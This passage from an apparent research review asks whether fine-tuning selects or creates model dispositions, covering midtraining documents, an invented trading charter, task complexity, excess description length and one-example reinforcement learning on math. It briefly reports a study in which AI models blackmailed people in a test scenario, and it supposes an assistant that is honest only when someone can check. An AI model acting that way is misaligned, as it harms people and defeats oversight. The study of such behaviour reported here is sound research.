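Li's group also tested whether documents can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained one model on documents that connected a preference for cream cheese with affordability, and another on documents that connected it with America. They then trained both models on the same examples in favor of cream cheese. If the documents work as intended, those examples should strengthen a different value in each model.

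Baines and colleagues repeated this on six models and added versions that skipped the cream cheese examples. They could then calculate whether the documents and the examples did more together than the sum of their separate effects:

(documents and examples) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

In six of twelve comparisons, the documents clearly changed what the model learned from the examples. One comparison was marginal, and five showed no clear effect. In three of the models, the documents about America made the answers more pro-American without the cream cheese examples than with them. This weakens the claim that documents steer later learning, though those models did learn from the documents, which changed their answers even without the examples.

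Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target such situations. In related experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

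Kutasov and colleagues call the constitution "new knowledge we want to teach," which sounds like creating a new disposition. But they explain the effect of the stories as selection, saying that the stories shift the base model's distribution of personas toward better-behaved ones.

Another of their experiments is stronger evidence for selection. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas, and its rate of harmful actions across three test scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had drafted those conversations itself, then rewritten the answers with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. A model that can write the right answers when given a few pages of guidance already has most of what those answers require, and the training made it behave that way without the guidance.

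OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. After reasoning training, the two still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, neither was consistently better behaved, though in some conversation tests both did better than a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient as a topic, regardless of the conduct they described. The experiment left out safety training and used fictional scenarios instead of explanations of a specification, so it doesn't refute the results at Anthropic. But it shows that training on a large number of documents about good conduct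 is not enough to instill it.

### Invented rules

Models had already been trained on text about blackmail and affordability, so it is hard to show that this further training created a new disposition. Baines and colleagues therefore invented a set of values. In their fictional world, AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year, then applies a series of tie-breakers, and never mentions cost. Other documents described clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

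The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on the charter documents and another on the profit documents. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 assignments, for which the two policies gave the same answer, and tested them on cases where the policies disagreed. The copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have made the difference. The model could not have learned the charter's rules in pretraining, because the charter didn't exist then.

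The new motive was easy to overturn. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the cheapest crew, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 gave evidence for one over the other. As with the planted documents, the number and content of the replacement examples mattered more than their share of the data.

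The documents also had a limited effect. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples openly followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven deciding rules, which appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the documents worked better when they showed the rules in use. Charter documents with worked cases raised the charter rate from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the practice raised it to 37%.

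The same team invented Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language. In this case, a small dataset did create a habit, at least a superficial one. The team trained models that had never seen a document about Python 4 on 256 examples, about 90% of them in the new dialect. When asked for Python 4 code, the models then ended their lines with a double semicolon, as the dialect requires, in every test. But they followed another rule, which requires programmers to reserve memory for each variable, in only 18% of tests. That rule involves estimating size as well as using new punctuation, so its difficulty may explain the low rate as much as its novelty does.

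Documents could teach rules that the examples left out. Without the documents, the models almost never followed four other rules of Python 4. After midtraining on them, GLM-4.5-Air followed those rules in about 75% of tests. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that didn't use the four rules then reduced the figure to about 50%.

Supporters of selection can point out that some of Python 4's conventions already existed in other languages. Programmers commonly write logical operators in capitals in the database language SQL, and a negative index excludes an item in the statistics language R, as in Python 4. But no earlier text contained this particular set of conventions under that name.

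### How small the datasets are

These experiments used very different amounts of data:

| Source | What the data was meant to add | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | Basic habits of Python 4 | 256 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | A response to a trigger | 250 documents, about 0.4 million tokens |
| Berglund and colleagues | The tasks of seven chatbots | 2,100 short descriptions |
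| Kutasov and colleagues | Sound advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A better prior about AIs, from stories alone | 14 million tokens |
| Baines and colleagues | The charter | 190 million tokens, counting four passes |
| OpenAI | Good conduct by AIs | About 340 million tokens |

A few people could write the datasets in the first three rows, but not the charter documents, which come to about 48 million tokens even when each document is counted only once. That is as much text as several hundred novels, and it is small only compared with pretraining data.

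They also required little human input. The charter fits on one page, and language models wrote the manuals, memos and incident reports that applied it. A page of human writing can therefore become a large training set, but the result depends on the models that expand it. A claim that "a little data" instilled the charter would be true only of the human contribution, since the model trained on much more text.

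In these experiments, the smallest datasets created narrow links, such as the one between a phrase and gibberish or between a language's name and its punctuation. The broader motives took millions of tokens or more. Of these, the ethical advice needed the fewest tokens, and the model could already write such advice before this training.

### Whether a new combination is a new disposition

A disposition consists largely of links between situations and behavior. Someone who starts taking off their shoes at the door has acquired a habit, even though they already knew about doors and shoes. By this standard, training that adds only a link still creates a disposition, even if a narrow one. If every part had to be new, nearly all learning after the earliest stages of pretraining would be ruled out, because later learning builds on what came before.

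The persona selection model leaves some room for training to create new dispositions. Marks and colleagues accept that some representations in a trained assistant don't come from pretraining. They also note that some traits a developer might want, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, are rare in people and fictional characters. They recommend adding a new kind of character with such traits to the training text, and they describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to do this. On this view, documents can create a character that post-training then draws out.

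However, the term "disposition" is too broad if it covers every new link a model learns. A model that learns the capital of an invented country acquires a tendency to answer one question correctly. That tendency isn't comparable to honesty, which matters because it also applies to cases that nobody listed in advance.

Selected and created behaviors differ most in how far they extend beyond the training data, with created ones so far extending only unevenly. Ninety harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography were enough to select a character, and the model gave misaligned answers that none of those facts contained. But after training on 190 million tokens about the charter, a model followed the charter's undemonstrated rules only about half the time. The evidence on created behaviors is limited, because it comes mostly from two invented settings, usually with one training run per condition,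 and developers may have better methods that they haven't published.

Baines and colleagues gave a midtrained Gemma model a short prompt that named the charter and instructed the model to follow it, but this produced no significant improvement either. The model followed the charter more often only when the prompt contained the full rules.

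## The case that the difference is one of degree, measured in bits

The selection and creation views both treat whether a model already had a behavior as a yes-or-no question. Some researchers instead ask how much information the training had to add. On their view, getting a model to answer in German and teaching it an invented language are far apart on the same scale. This approach grew out of a dispute over whether post-training is superficial.

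### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows it should use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou's group collected 1,000 prompts with responses, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. A model trained on these examples followed instructions well.

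In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether a small set of examples is enough by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of them. Scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering kept improving along a power law, in which each doubling of the data changes the result by the same factor. Post-training also made the models much better at using new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification."

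Nathan Lambert, who has written a book on post-training, also thinks of post-training as elicitation, but he calls the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects. He objects to the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on some math problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. In his course slides, he treats the hypothesis as the strong version of an old dismissal of post-training as "just style transfer." His position is consistent, because an ability can come from pretraining and still be of little use until post-training brings it out.

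In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) objected that studies like *LIMA* show only that superficial methods work to some degree. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show after training changes only its output layer, and found that superficial knowledge alone wasn't enough for math problems. But another researcher could define it differently, and the dispute was hard to settle because the hypothesis didn't define "knowledge," "capabilities" or "superficial."

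### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with the lengths of computer programs. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score d, written C(T at d), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches an average score of d. The conditional complexity, C(T at d | model), is the length of the shortest such program when the program can also use the model's parameters. The difference is the information the model contains about the task:

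I(T at d; model) = C(T at d) − C(T at d | model)

A short program is therefore not enough to show that a model already had an ability. Printing 100 random digits takes about 332 bits with or without a language model, so the model contains no information about them. By contrast, a program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to read English, plan a solution and calculate. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need long programs without a pretrained model but short ones with one.

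No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained either a prompt with a few examples, training data with code to fine-tune the model on it, or a finished add-on such as a LoRA adapter. They counted the script and its data toward a program's length, but not standard software libraries. The programs compress text using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes few bits.

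Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the open model Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly worked by prompting the model, and the script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If this program used a prompt, its examples took about 650 bits.

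With 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, the same model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Reaching the highest score on instruction following took about 1.25 megabytes.

These results are compatible with the power law that Raghavendra's group found, because complexity depends on the target score. The first program brought Olmo3 32B to 72% with half a kilobyte, while the next six points required up to 275 times as many bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen's method of training only the output layer, which produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The method's failure on math is therefore weak evidence about what the rest of the network contains.

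However, a short program doesn't imply a small training set, because the program's length doesn't include the work of finding it. The math adapters were trained on about 395,000 examples.

### What pretraining and post-training each change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. When they started from a randomly initialized Olmo3 7B, their best program solved 1.1% of the math problems. When they started from the pretrained model, the best program solved 67.6% and was about 625 kilobytes long. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes improved the score little. Post-training raised the best scores somewhat, but its main effect was to shorten the program needed for a high score.

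Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. But the program would also get shorter if post-training had taught the model something new, since information once in the program would now be in the parameters. Olmo3's post-training covered 45 billion tokens and included training data for both the math and the instruction tests, which they acknowledge as a partial explanation. The result from before post-training is better evidence for selection. If 625 kilobytes can bring a pretrained model to 67.6%, reaching that score requires adding no more information than that.

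For another model, SmolLM3, the corresponding program was 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself, so it was in effect a complete copy of the fine-tuned parameters. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the same training would produce the same parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the data takes about 30 million bits, less than a thousandth of 6.2 gigabytes. The larger figure therefore reflects how they stored the change rather than how much the model had to learn.

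A short program can also specify something new. The rules in Baines and colleagues' one-page trading charter were new, but a program that puts the charter in the prompt needs only a few kilobytes, because models can already read rules and compare cases. Task complexity measures how little a program must add to get a behavior from a model, so it doesn't distinguish a behavior the model already represented from one it can easily assemble.

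### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues use a quantity called excess description length (EDL) to measure the information that a particular training run adds. To derive it, they imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of an untrained model. Both know the training procedure and have the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers, so she sends him the answers one at a time.

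Alice encodes each answer using the current model's predictions. The number of bits an answer takes is the model's loss on it. Alice and Bob then both train on the answer, so their copies stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

Some of those bits never become useful knowledge. If the final model still has an average loss of L on new questions, then about L bits of each answer remain unpredictable to it. Subtracting L for each of the n examples leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions:

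EDL = (loss₁ − L) + (loss₂ − L) + … + (lossₙ − L)

Two hypothetical runs of 1,000 examples both reduce the loss from 4 bits to 1. In the sudden run, the loss is 4 bits on the first example and 1 bit on each of the rest. In the gradual run, it falls by the same amount after every example.

| Run | Total cost of the answers | Unpredictable part (1,000 × 1 bit) | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1,003 bits | 1,000 bits | 3 bits |
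| Gradual | about 2,501.5 bits | 1,000 bits | about 1,501.5 bits |

Tests before and after training would not distinguish the two runs. But the gradual run absorbed about 500 times as much information, as we would expect if it had to build an ability that the sudden run only had to select.

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and dataset. If a lower learning rate spread the gradual run's decline over 10,000 examples, the run's EDL would be about 15,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence legitimate because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, but they advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. They have developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to RLVR.

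A very small EDL is also hard to measure in a long run. Donoway and colleagues show that the random variation in EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the loss on each answer varies by about 1 bit around its average, the total over 1,000 examples varies by about 32 bits, ten times the EDL of the sudden run.

### What counts as absorbed information

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to explain how EDL behaves. Suppose the correct answers are coin flips. Each one takes 1 bit to send, and a new flip still takes 1 bit after training, so the EDL of 1,000 examples is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. A large network could memorize all 1,000 flips, but that wouldn't help it predict the next one.

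Now suppose a task consists of 100 separate facts. Each example shows one fact at random, the model knows a fact after seeing it once, and knowing it saves 1 bit on any question about it. The first few examples have little effect on the average test question, because most questions are about facts the model hasn't seen. Later examples add more, until most of them repeat known facts. Donoway and colleagues derive a formula for this case:

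EDL per example = (100/n) × [1 − (1 + n/100) × e^(−n/100)]

| Examples (n) | Total EDL, 100 facts | EDL per example, 100 facts | EDL per example, sudden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 26 bits | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 179 | 53 bits | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 96 bits | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 | 0.003 |

For the 100 facts, EDL per example rises to a peak at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, while for the sudden run it falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose the first shape as a sign of teaching and the second as a sign of elicitation. To use these signs, a researcher would train the same model on datasets of increasing size and see whether EDL per example ever rises.

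Learning the output format can obscure how EDL per example changes as a model learns the task itself. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" may learn the wording from a few examples and the arithmetic much later. EDL per example can then fall while the model finishes learning the wording, and rise once its arithmetic improves. A short experiment could end before the rise, making teaching look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

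Rare situations have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. This is reasonable for a measure of average performance, but it is a problem for measuring dispositions, because the situations that matter may be rare. For example, an assistant that is honest except when nobody can check might differ from an honest one in very few conversations.

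### How many bits one label can carry

A learner that has narrowed a task to m equally likely rules needs log₂ m bits to identify the right one. Donoway and colleagues argue that a single example can sometimes supply all of these bits, even if its label is only yes or no. This would help explain how one example can elicit an ability.

Their formal proposition doesn't cover that case. It assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that m/k of the m rules predict each of the k possible labels. Both can hold only if m/k = 1, so there must be as many rules as labels. For a yes-or-no label, that means two rules, and the label supplies 1 bit.

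A binary label can provide more than one bit when unequal numbers of rules predict each answer. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" provides log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and identifies the rule, but the learner should expect it only once in 1,024 times. A "no" provides about 0.0014 bits and eliminates one rule. The average is about 0.011 bits per label.

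The average is highest, at exactly 1 bit, when half the rules predict each answer. The mutual information between a label and the rule is the average information that one provides about the other. A basic result in information theory is that it can't exceed the entropy of either variable, but Donoway and colleagues write that it can be much larger than the label's entropy. One surprising yes-or-no label can carry 10 bits, but the average for a learner with accurate expectations is at most 1 bit.

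A person who knows the right rule can beat this average by choosing questions whose true answers the model assigns low probability. Part of the information then comes from the choice of questions. EDL doesn't count that part, because Alice and Bob have the same questions from the start.

A written answer can convey more than one bit. One well-chosen demonstration could supply the 10 bits needed to raise a persona's odds from 1:1,000 to even, which would usually take at least ten yes-or-no verdicts.

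### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to real models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments in their theoretical paper. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in the elicitation cases but first rose in the teaching cases. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

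The most informative test changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on a related task. Learning the first skill reduced the information needed for the related task by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the first skill themselves, they didn't have to guess what was in the pretraining text.

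Donoway and colleagues also found that small add-ons began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. They say the reason for these thresholds is an open question. The lower threshold can't simply be a storage limit, since each parameter can evidently absorb a whole bit during teaching.

### Training a handful of parameters

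Another way to limit the information is to restrict how many numbers training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, and recording which ones were trained adds little, because a short program could regenerate the random choice.

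*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, each of which sets the strength of a fixed, random change to the network. Training them with GRPO on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, from 76% to 91%. With four answers per problem and three passes through the data, the checker graded about 90,000 answers, but 13 numbers of 16 bits each can store at most 208 bits. Unlike EDL, this limit doesn't depend on the learning rate.

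The methods of grade-school arithmetic are unlikely to fit in 208 bits, the space of 26 typed characters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

Part of the gain may come from the test setup. In a second set of results, training 13 parameters raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. The gains were larger on harder problems. Across six math benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full training.

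Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers improved the model much less, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think this is because a demonstration contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, and nothing in it marks which ones do. A reward carries far less information, but all of it is about whether the answer was right.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters.

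*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar effect of model size in supervised fine-tuning. Training on as few as 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions improved. EDL measures improvement in loss, so a small model could absorb bits about how DeepSeek R1 writes without solving more problems.

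Neither task complexity nor EDL is easy to apply to dispositions. Task complexity needs a scoring rule, which is hard to write for honesty. EDL uses test questions of the same kind as the training data, so it leaves out effects on other subjects. In the insecure-code experiments, EDL would have measured how well the model learned to write insecure code but not its broad misalignment.

### Questions that divide the three views

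Several questions could help decide between selection, creation and a difference of degree:

- **Did the model represent the behavior before training?** Pure selection requires that it did. On the creation view, researchers should sometimes find no trace of the behavior beforehand. Counting bits can't settle this, because two models with the same EDL can have very different internal representations.
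- **Does each added example contribute less from the start, or more at first?** A steady decline suggests that the examples are picking out something the model has. An initial rise suggests that it is collecting parts it lacked, provided the researcher has separated format from content.
- **Does the same small dataset work on every model?** If examples only select, they should fail on a model that never learned the behavior. If they fully specify it, any model that can learn from them should acquire it. The small Qwen models' failure with 29 solutions fits selection, although those models may simply have been too weak to use what they learned.
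- **How far does the behavior spread beyond the examples?** Selection predicts a wider spread than creation, as in the contrast between the Hitler facts and the charter.
- **Is there a gap between cheap and expensive behaviors?** If nearly every behavior costs either a few bits or a great many, "elicited" and "taught" name two real groups. If the costs are spread evenly, the boundary is a convention. Teaching a model only part of a skill beforehand should produce cases in between, which would be a direct test.
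- **How much information does it take to remove the behavior?** If ten bits of evidence were enough to select a persona, ten bits against it might be enough to undo the change. A disposition built from many examples might be harder to dislodge, but the 164 examples that overturned the charter are a reason for doubt.

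## Reinforcement learning from a single math problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training the model instead on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

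One problem can hardly teach a model algebra, geometry and probability, so this looks like a clear case of selecting abilities the model already had. Most of the details support that interpretation, but they also show that a model can be trained a great deal on a single example.

### Choosing the problem

Before the one-example runs, Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from a public collection and trained the model on all of them for 500 steps. They recorded how often it solved each problem on each pass through the data, then ranked the problems by how much that success rate varied.

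The top-ranked problem is about wind on a sail. The pressure P varies with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail. The model has to find the velocity that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet:

k = 4 / (2 × 8³) = 1/256

V³ = 32 × 256 / 4 = 2,048

V ≈ 12.699

Before any training, the model usually reached the cube root of 2,048. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% were 12.8, the answer in the answer key. The example therefore supplied no new method, and at first it rewarded a slightly less accurate answer than the model's usual one. Correcting the answer key to 12.7 made little difference.

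The score of 73.6% comes from a different problem, ranked thirteenth, about a line that crosses a circle. The base model already solved that one in 21.9% of samples. The sail problem did nearly as well, and the two together did slightly better than all 1,209:

| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Circle | 73.6% | 35.7% |
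| Sail and circle | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported scores for the copy with the best average on these same tests. This slightly inflates every trained score, so differences of about a point mean little.

The choice of problem mattered less than the ranking suggests. Of the 14 problems tested individually, 12 raised the best MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points, including two from near the bottom of the ranking. One of the two exceptions had a wrong label that the model almost never produced, and the other was too hard for the model.

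Training on the circle problem improved the model's performance in algebra and number theory as well as geometry. It also raised the model's score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 math problems lowered it to 42.2%.

A problem's difficulty may affect what training on it strengthens in a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared the internal features of models after one-example training. Easy problems strengthened features linked to simple arithmetic, and medium ones strengthened those linked to active problem-solving steps. Hard problems mostly strengthened features linked to connective filler, which is common in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is valid.

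### Where the gain came from

Before training, only about 60% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 responses contained a final answer in the box the prompt asked for, and about 40% ended in repetition. In one, the model copied out the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over.

To see how much of the gain came from fixing this, Wang and colleagues rewarded any boxed answer to the sail problem, right or wrong. The MATH-500 score rose to 65.4%, so learning to finish with a boxed answer could account for about 29 of the 37 points gained, or four-fifths. It could also account for two-thirds of the average gain across the six tests. Format explained a similar share of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems.

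The remaining gain seems to come from more than formatting. Between steps 60 and 1,860, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0% even though the share of responses with a boxed answer fell from 97.4% to 94.2%. The label also contributed to the gain. The best score was 64.4% when Wang and colleagues replaced 12.8 with a large number that the model never guessed, and 57.0% when they replaced it with 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give.

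Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward. Their version of GRPO includes an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible next tokens. Twenty steps with this term alone raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4%. With further training, the output became random and the score fell to zero. The entropy term contains no information about mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to do whatever produced this gain. They suspect that the term also works by fixing the format. It may just make the model less likely to get stuck in a loop.

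Another experiment used only the hardest step of the sail problem, calculating the cube root of 2,048. Training on that step gave 65.4%, the same as rewarding the format. If the original problem had worked by teaching the model that step, the shorter version should have done about as well. Wang and colleagues think the full problem helps because it gives the model more varied reasoning to practice.

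The strongest evidence for selection comes from prompting. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem, with a solution written by the model, in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after one-example training. The same kind of prompt gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a score of 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after training. Prompting alone therefore produced most of the larger model's gain, but it left the smaller model well below its trained score.

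### Improvement after the problem was solved

By step 100, the model was solving its training problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising. The model trained on the sail problem gained another 3.4 points on the six-test average between steps 100 and 1,540. The model trained on the circle problem gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

This is surprising because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is correct. The entropy term maintained the signal by causing occasional mistakes, and a single wrong answer in a group has a strong effect. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after about step 150.

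Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model then keeps trying new ways of reasoning, and that training discourages those that make it fail on the problem it can already solve. They have not tested this explanation rigorously.

As training went on, the model also used the words "rethink," "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its answers to test problems, especially after about step 1,250. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring a disposition. The base model already used these words sometimes, which suggests that training strengthened an existing habit. But counting words is a crude measure, since a model can write "recheck" without checking anything.

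Late in training, at step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of nonsense in several languages. It still scored 74% on MATH-500 and its answers there remained readable, so its output on the training problem was a poor guide to how it performed on other problems.

### One problem, 1.9 million answers

Each training step used 128 copies of the same problem about a sail and sampled eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 in all. The model wrote about 1.9 million answers over 1,860 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not save computation and may need more of it than ordinary training.

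The human input was still only a three-sentence problem and its label, plus the work of choosing them. However, a small input doesn't prove that training can only select among abilities the model already has. The rules of Go are short, but AI systems have discovered new strategies by playing Go against themselves. Practice can create a skill from very little human input if the task keeps getting harder. The sail problem stayed the same, and the model could solve it almost every time by step 100. This is a better reason than the size of the dataset to doubt that one-example training creates much.

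### Other models

Wang and colleagues also tried the sail problem on other models. These are average scores on the same six math tests:

| Model | Before | Sail problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
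| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on one problem came close to matching training on the full set mainly for the specialized math models. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, it produced about two-thirds of the full set's gain. The Llama model gained little from either training set. Part of the difference between models may come from the choice of problem, since the ranking was based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

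In *Spurious Rewards*, a study mainly about random and incorrect rewards, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried training ten models on a single example. One-example training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points from a full dataset with correct labels. With few exceptions, the Llama and OLMo models gained nothing from the single example. The OLMo models did improve when trained on the full dataset, so they could learn from this kind of training.

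This pattern supports selection. Training on the sail problem seems to bring out a way of working that the Qwen models learned in pretraining. If it had taught a generally useful skill, it should have helped more kinds of models. But these runs lasted only about 100 steps, too few to show the slow improvement that Wang and colleagues saw later in training.

### One designed problem for several sciences

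In January 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues asked in *One Sample to Rule Them All* whether a specially designed problem could improve reasoning in several sciences. They had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write problems that combined physics, chemistry and biology. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem required, and the researchers chose the problem that required the broadest range.

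The winning problem describes a DNA fragment with eight G–C pairs, each held together by three hydrogen bonds, and three A–T pairs, each held together by two. Breaking a mole of these bonds takes 20 kilojoules. The model has to find the minimum number of photons, at a wavelength of 400 nanometers, that could break every bond in one molecule:

Bonds = 8 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 30

Energy needed = 30 × 20,000 / (6.022 × 10²³) ≈ 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

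Energy per photon ≈ 4.970 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

Two photons supply about 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, just short of the energy needed, so the answer based on the problem's figures is 3, but the label is 2. Li and colleagues took their labels from answers that the AI models agreed on. As with the sail problem, a slightly wrong label didn't prevent a large gain.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on one specially designed problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 answers per step, or about 287,000 in total. Its average score across subject areas rose from 6.4% to 30.8%. Training on two sets of more than 1,000 math problems each gave averages of 19.5% and 25.0%. The three methods were about equal in mathematics, so the single problem's advantage came entirely from other subjects. The special design added little, since training on one ordinary prealgebra problem gave an average of 29.2%.

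The biology score changed the most, rising from 5.1% to 54.2%. A problem about photons and hydrogen bonds can't have taught the model that much biology. The biology tests are largely multiple choice, often with about ten options, so 5.1% is worse than guessing and suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Without any training, adding one prealgebra example to the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3%. The model must already have known most of the biology it needed.

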